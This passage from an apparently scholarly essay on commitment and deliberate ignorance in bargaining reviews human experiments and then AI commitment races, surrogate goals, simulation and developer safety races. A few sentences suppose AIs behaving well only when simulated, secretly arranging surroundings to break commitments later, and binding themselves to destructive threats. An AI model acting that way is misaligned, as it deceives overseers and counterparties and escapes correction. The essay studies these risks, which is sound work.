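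Deliberate ignorance helps to tell the two explanations apart. If ignorance works as a commitment, it should work at least as well when it is chosen, since a driver who blindfolds himself is just as blind as one who has lost his glasses. But an excuse is less convincing from someone who arranged to have it. Acceptance was 94% when the experimenters kept the proposer ignorant, 58% when he chose ignorance himself, and 69% when the experimenters informed him without asking. The groups are small, but the pattern suggests that ignorance worked as an excuse. Deliberate ignorance did work well in Copenhagen, but there A had to predict what B would do, and B was asking for no more than half.

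A proposer in the Cologne experiment can still lose by learning the facts, but he loses an excuse, not the ability to commit. The value of the excuse may also depend on how little the responder loses by refusing the unequal offer, which was only €1. If refusing cost a month's wages, the responder might accept the offer from any proposer, and the proposer would gain little from ignorance.

### When ignorance invites exploitation

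Ignorance can also be a disadvantage when the other side knows about it. Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, gave bargainers different information and varied whether it was common knowledge. According to Conrads and Irlenbusch's summary, informed bargainers tended to exploit uninformed ones by offering less to opponents they knew were unaware of the size of the sum.

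Schelling's condition is met here, yet the ignorant party does worse. This is probably because someone who does not know whether there is $10 or $100 to share cannot tell whether an offer of $5 is generous or insulting. She has no clear reason to refuse it, and the other side knows this. In Copenhagen, by contrast, B knew that there were 100 points but could not see the demand that would have given her a reason to settle for less than half.

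An older experiment by Siegel and Fouraker (1960), which Conrads and Irlenbusch also describe, fits this distinction. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a price and a quantity. The buyer knew what each deal would be worth to both of them, while the seller knew only what it would be worth to himself. The seller tended to do better, but the difference was not significant. Siegel and Fouraker thought that the seller aimed higher and conceded less because he did not know what the buyer stood to gain and so could not form realistic expectations.

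Merely having the option to learn something can hurt a player too. *Information acquisition in the ultimatum game* (Poulsen and Tan, 2007) reports an experiment in which a responder set the lowest offer she would accept, while the proposer decided whether to learn this minimum, for free, before making his offer. A proposer who knows the minimum can do no better than to offer it, so a responder who expects him to look should set it high. He cannot prevent this by declining to look, because she sets her minimum without seeing his decision.

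In an earlier version of the study, Poulsen and Tan (2004) report that the option to get the information lowered proposers' payoffs on average and raised responders', but by less than theory predicts. Some proposers refused the information, and others used it to make what they call self-servingly fair offers. According to Conrads and Irlenbusch, about a third stayed uninformed and offered half. The share of proposers who got the information grew over time. As with Young and Belmonte's oracle, a player may be better off if the information is unavailable. A proposer would also be better off if the responder could see them refuse it, like the B players whose choice A could see.

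Sometimes it helps if the other side can see that a player is informed. In *Ultimatum Offers and the Role of Transparency*, Gehrig, Güth and Levinský let proposers buy information about what the responder would get if the deal failed. Responders accepted more offers when they could see whether the proposer had bought it, and the information was then worth more to the individual and to the pair. Participants still bought more information than its value justified, which is further evidence of the bias Poulsen describes.

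### How hard people press a commitment

People may also hesitate to use a commitment that does not depend on ignorance. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had 288 students in Jena bargain over €12 for 16 rounds, with a new partner each round. A proposer offered a split to a responder. If the deal failed, the proposer got €2 and the responder nothing. In one version, the responder could announce a minimum beforehand, and the computer would reject any lower offer. A proposer who cares only about money should meet any minimum up to €10, because that leaves him at least the €2 he would get without a deal, so the responder should commit to €10.

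No responder did. The average commitment was about €6.40, including a version in which the proposer could commit at the same time. In the ordinary game without commitments, however, seven proposers asked for €10 or more for themselves, 39 times in all. A general dislike of inequality does not explain why responders with equally strong bargaining power asked for so much less. Chlaß and Miettinen favour explanations based on reciprocity and on a concern for equal opportunities. A responder who sets a high minimum leaves few options for the proposer, who may resent this enough to let the deal fail.

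Even these modest commitments helped the players who made them. When only responders could commit, they earned about €2.30 more by the last rounds than in the ordinary game, while proposers earned about the same. Agreement was about 21 percentage points more likely. As in Copenhagen, the player who committed gained mainly because fewer deals failed.

When both sides could commit at once, the proposer should in theory have waited, since he could then match whatever the responder had committed to. Proposers committed anyway. With experience, almost everyone on both sides chose 5 or 6, and almost no deals failed. Schelling's letter writers, who bind themselves to incompatible prices, fare much worse. The participants in Jena had many rounds in which to settle on an obvious equal split, which bargainers who disagree about what is fair don't have.

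The computer in the Jena experiment made every commitment irrevocable. Chlaß and Miettinen describe a related experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024), in which responders also chose how much it would cost them to back down. Proposers conceded more when that cost was high enough to make the commitment credible, but responders often set it too low. People who had to keep themselves uninformed might likewise leave themselves a way to get the information, and an experiment that enforces their first decision prevents them from doing so.

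## Commitment and knowledge among AI agents and AI developers

In Copenhagen and Jena, a computer enforced people's commitments. An AI agent or its developer might be able to enforce the agent's commitments by changing its code. Other parties might be able to read that code, or run a copy of it to see what the agent will do. These abilities affect how credible the agent's commitments are and how much each side knows when the agent makes them.

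### How an AI agent might bind itself

*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* is a 2020 survey from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between powerful AIs. It covers several ways such AIs could make their commitments credible to one another and finds serious problems with all of them.

The most obvious way for AIs to make their commitments credible to each other is to let each other read their code. This would work for a short program written by hand, but today's AIs are large neural networks, and reading their code reveals little about what they intend. Two AIs with different training might understand each other less well than two people do, because people share an evolutionary history. An AI could rebuild itself in a more readable form, but it might first change something in its surroundings that would later let it break its commitment.

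AIs could also pay for a much more capable system to inspect them all and report whether they mean what they say. This would be expensive, and it is unclear how much more capable the inspector would have to be. The survey notes that people can't explain most of what a worm with 302 neurons does. One reader replied that the comparison may be unfair, because biologists know how the worm's neurons are connected but not how strong the connections are, whereas an inspector could have an exact copy of an AI.

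Another way to commit is to delegate. A manager whose only job is to keep a company in the market may fight a price war that the owners would avoid. This works only if rivals believe the owners will not step in. A simple automatic device, such as one that retaliates when a sensor is triggered, is easier to understand, but it cannot carry out a complicated agreement. It could also retaliate by mistake, since unusual weather has caused false alarms in nuclear warning systems. A good reputation is weak evidence that an AI will keep its word, because an AI with long-term plans would do so while the stakes were low, whatever it meant to do later.

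Most of these methods need effort from the other side, so promises are easier to verify than threats. An AI that hopes to trade has a reason to inspect its partner, but the target of a threat has no reason to help make it credible. If the threatener knows that the target will refuse to inspect it, the threat may not be worth making. The target then has the same advantage as Schelling's bargainer who cannot receive letters. Simple automatic devices are the exception, because they need little inspection and are well suited to destructive threats.

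### The race to commit before learning

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo is more confident that AIs could bind themselves, since they could "just alter the code". In *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019), he argues that this could be disastrous. His argument concerns agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences, regardless of how a situation came about. If such an agent learns that a rival has made a binding demand, it gives in whenever fighting would be worse for it. The rival can predict this, so it has reason to make the demand. Each agent therefore wants to commit before it learns what the other has committed to, which creates a commitment race.

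A simple example, not Kokotajlo's, shows the problem. Two agents, A and B, have 100 points to share. Each can look at what the other has done before making a demand, or commit to demanding 60 without looking. If both look, they settle on 50 each. Each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B looks | B commits to 60 unseen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A looks** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **A commits to 60 unseen** | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

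An agent that looks at its rival's commitment and finds a demand for 60 can do no better than take the remaining 40. The agent would have liked to insist on 50, but its rival has no reason to believe it will, because the agent now knows that insisting would leave it with nothing. This commitment hazard gives the agent a reason not to look, but if neither agent looks, both get nothing.

The payoffs have the same structure as the game of chicken. If the rival commits with probability *p*, looking earns an expected 50 - 10*p* points and committing earns 60 - 60*p*, so committing is better when *p* is below 20%. In the equilibrium where both agents choose at random, each commits 20% of the time, both commit in 4% of games, and each expects 48 points. Larger demands make the outcome much worse. If the agents commit to demanding 90 points instead of 60, the threshold rises to 80%, both commit in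 64% of games, and each expects only 18 points.

Agents in a commitment race may not learn of each other's commitments in time. They are then like the Copenhagen pairs in which one player had not looked and the other did not know this. Most deals in those pairs failed.

Kokotajlo stresses that committing "first" depends on what an agent has learned about its rival when it commits, not necessarily on clock time. An agent can learn a good deal just by thinking. If it works out that its rival will probably demand 60, it is in much the same position as if it had seen the demand. Agents therefore have a reason to commit before they have thought very hard, when they are most likely to make a mistake.

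In his example, two AIs each decide early on to punish anyone who bullies them. Both count demanding more than a fair share as bullying, but they use different formulas to calculate fair shares. Years later they meet and find themselves committed to war, though neither set out to exploit anyone.

Kokotajlo called his claims "weakly held" when he published them, though in 2020 he added that the problem was among the most important to think about. One objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He replies that people can't bind themselves at will, and that some AIs may be harder to retaliate against and care less about their reputations. The first reply depends on AIs being able to make credible commitments, which is doubtful according to the survey. If an AI can bind itself but can't prove it, it has less to gain from committing early, but two such AIs could still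 make incompatible commitments.

### Choosing a policy in advance

Some decision theorists think that information would never harm a well-designed agent. Such an agent is "updateless". It uses its initial beliefs to choose a policy, which is a plan for how to respond to anything it might learn. It then follows this plan even if something else later looks better. In the example, an updateless agent could choose to demand 50 whatever its rival has done. A rival that understood this would gain nothing by committing to 60.

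The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defends this view in the discussion of Martín Soto's post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024). He says that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because it responds to news as its earlier self would have wanted. This resembles Whitmeyer's result that full commitment removes the harm from free information.

Soto agrees that updateless agents can learn safely in this sense, but objects that they still have to choose a policy, and the best one depends on what they believe at the start. An agent that thinks 90% of its rivals will back down expects 54 points from demanding 60 unconditionally, which is better than an equal split. If two such agents meet, they both get nothing. A policy that depends on what the rival does would avoid this, but could let the rival exploit the agent. Soto argues that no rule for choosing a policy works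 for every set of beliefs.

Yudkowsky expects very intelligent agents to find a way to coordinate. Soto replies that intelligence does not make every task easier. A better Go player can beat a human more easily, but not a copy of itself. Likewise, smarter agents may find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to get a little more than their share. Updatelessness seems to remove the commitment hazard, because new information no longer weakens the agent's resolve, but two updateless agents can still make incompatible commitments.

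A less rigid policy is to give in to unfair demands only some of the time. If a rival demands 60 of 100 points and the agent accepts the remaining 40 slightly less than five times in six, the rival can expect slightly less than 50 points on average and would do better to ask for half. This deters the rival only if it takes the policy into account before committing. If the rival sincerely believes that 60 is its fair share and won't accept less, about a sixth of their deals will fail.

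### Delays and cheaper conflicts

A mandatory delay before commitments become binding could prevent some collisions. Suppose agents register their commitments on a shared system, and each has an hour to withdraw. If A registers a demand for 60 and B registers the same demand a minute later, both can see that the demands conflict and that A came first. Because B registered later, the system lets it withdraw on the condition that A does not. A then gets 60 and B gets 40, instead of both getting nothing. Each agent's final decision has to stay secret until its hour is up, or the agents would race to announce that they will not withdraw.

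Agents would still hurry to register under this system because they still benefit from being first. B might also refuse to withdraw, hoping that A will fear a collision and withdraw instead. And the delay achieves nothing if agents can bind themselves somewhere else. A 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk describes a more general problem with conditional commitments. If an agent will drop its demand when a rival makes an incompatible one, the rival has a reason to demand a lot, so the agent may prefer a commitment without that condition.

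The agenda focuses on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. They make conflict less harmful without changing the agents' demands. For example, two AIs could agree that if their demands are incompatible, they will compete for control without using doomsday weapons. An AI could also adopt a surrogate goal. Suppose an AI that cares about a power station comes to care just as much about a worthless token. A threatener could get the same concessions by threatening the token, and if it carried out the threat, only the token would be lost.

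However, agents may demand more if they expect conflict to be less harmful. In the 100-point example, suppose a collision starts a war in which each agent loses 100 points. Committing is then worthwhile only if the rival has less than about a 7% chance of committing. If a safe Pareto improvement turns the war into a harmless stalemate worth 0, the threshold goes back up to 20%. In the equilibrium where both agents choose at random whether to commit, they collide about nine times as often as before, and each expects 48 points instead of 49.3. The improvement is guaranteed only if the agents keep their original strategies.

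The agenda recognises this problem, and says that agents will agree to a safe Pareto improvement only if agreeing does not encourage higher demands. It remains unclear how to ensure this. The agents must also all prefer the same improvement. Surrogate goals, one of the remedies, may work only if an AI adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments, so committing too early could rule them out. Developers could also rule them out by accident, for example by forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval, even if no human is left to give it.

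### When one agent can simulate another

An agent's promises can be more credible when others can predict what it will do. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who is considering letting a company's AI manage her $100,000 in savings. If the AI is honest, she and the company each gain $25,000. The company could instead have it steal her savings and the profit, $150,000 in all. Alice can't tell which it will do, so she turns the company down.

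The company then shares enough code for her to simulate the AI for $7,000. There is now an equilibrium in which the AI is honest 93% of the time, and Alice simulates it five times out of six and otherwise trusts it blindly. On average she gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000. There is still an equilibrium in which she turns the company down, but the chance of being checked lets them trade.

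In another of their games, the ability to simulate leaves both players worse off. One founder invites another to join a startup. If she accepts, the business succeeds and each gets 100. She then puts the profit in an account protected by a four-letter password. If the first founder guesses the password, he steals the money and gets 200, while she gets -10. If he guesses wrong, he goes to jail and gets -999. There are 456,976 possible passwords, so he won't try, and she can safely accept.

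Now suppose he can simulate her choice of password. Stealing would give him 200 minus the cost of the simulation, which is more than 100 if the simulation costs less than 100. She foresees this and turns him down, so both lose the 100 they would have had. This is a clear commitment hazard, because he could credibly promise not to steal only while he couldn't find out the password. He loses even if he never runs a simulation, and promising not to run one won't help. She would trust him again if the simulation cost more than 100.

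The power to simulate can also hurt the player who has it and no one else. In the next game, the row player chooses Up or Down and gets the first payoff in each cell.

| | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player does better with Left whatever the row player does, so the row player chooses Down and gets 2. But if the column player expects the row player to simulate it and respond to the result, it can choose Right. The row player's best response is then Up, which gives the column player 2 instead of 1 and the row player only 1. When simulation is free, both outcomes are equilibria. If someone pays the row player to simulate, only the one that is worse for the row player remains. The row player is in the same position as the driver whose good eyesight lets his rival rely on him to swerve.

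These results assume that simulation is perfectly accurate and that only one side can do it. Kovařík and colleagues point out that the other side might share fake code, or change the real code afterwards. An AI that could tell when it was being simulated could behave well in the simulation and badly outside it.

### What language models do with private information

Tests on actual AI agents have so far provided little evidence about commitment. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate the sale of a car. The buyer and seller had to agree on ten terms, including price, colour and warranty, and each side had its own priorities. In some negotiations, one or both sides received a ranked list of what the other wanted. The researchers ran 100 negotiations for each condition and scored each side's result from 0, the point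 at which it would walk away, to 1, its ideal deal.

| Who received the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Neither** | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| **Buyer only** | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| **Seller only** | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| **Both** | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Sellers did not gain from knowing what the buyer wanted. Their score fell by 0.044, but this could be chance, since each score had a standard error of about 0.02. The buyer's gain of 0.069 is less likely to be chance. The models' written reasoning shows that they understood the information. Informed sellers used it to give buyers what they wanted, often without asking for anything in return. Requiring both sides to state what they would give and what they wanted for it did not make the deals more efficient.

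This experiment looks like a case of information harming the party that has it, but it does not test commitment. The sellers did worse because they gave too much away, not because the buyers stopped believing a threat or promise. No agent could bind itself or refuse the information, and the experiment did not vary whether the other side knew who had it. It also used Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, two 2025 models well behind the best current ones, which may bargain differently.

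A search found no experiments from 2025 or 2026 that let language models choose not to know something while bargaining. Such an experiment should be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give models the game that Poulsen and Roos used in Copenhagen. If a model chose not to see its rival's demand, they could enforce that choice by leaving the demand out of the model's input.

### Races between developers

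Information about rivals can also make AI development more dangerous without weakening anyone's commitments. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager 2023) models two states competing to build a powerful and dangerous technology, such as advanced AI. Each state decides how much to invest in safety, and each unit of safety reduces its performance in the race by one unit. The winner deploys the technology, and if it has invested too little in safety, a disaster may harm both states equally.

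The simplest case is one in which both states' capabilities are public and the better performer always wins. A state gets 1 if it wins and the technology works, 1 - *η* if its rival wins and the technology works, and 0 in a disaster. The number *η* therefore measures how much a state minds losing. Let *s* be the leader's level of safety, which is also the probability that its technology works. The other state can expect (1 - *η*)*s* if it loses, so it is willing to cut its own safety to that level in order to win. To stay ahead, the leader can be safer than its rival only by as much as its lead in capability, Δ. This gives

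*s* - (1 - *η*)*s* = Δ, so *s* = Δ/*η*, up to a maximum of 1.

If *η* is 0.9, a leader that is 0.9 ahead can be perfectly safe. With a lead of 0.45 the risk of disaster is 50%, and with a lead of 0.09 it is 90%.

Revealing capabilities in a race between states has two opposing effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less and can be more careful, while states that discover they are close take less care over safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless a small lead in performance makes victory very likely. In one version of their model, public information becomes more dangerous than private information, where each state knows only its own capabilities, once a lead of 0.1 gives about a 65% chance of winning. They also find that the race is never more dangerous, and is often safer, when states know no one's capabilities, including their own, than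 when they have private information, because a state that learns it is weak has more reason to take risks.

Their historical examples illustrate the model but do not test it. They count the space race as a close race with public information, because the United States sped up its satellite programme after the launch of Sputnik in October 1957. They count the missile race as one with a large gap and private information. The Soviet Union exaggerated its missile production, and the United States, believing it was behind, built missiles rapidly. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. But both races involved the same two countries at the same time and used closely related rockets, so classifying them is partly a matter of judgement.

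In this model, news that the race is close does harm because safety measures then reduce each state's chance of winning by more. This is not a commitment hazard, because neither state makes a threat or promise that the other could stop believing. The news could also create a commitment hazard if two developers had promised each other to meet a safety standard. Each would then have more reason to break the promise, and if each knew that the other had heard the news, neither could rely on the other to keep it.
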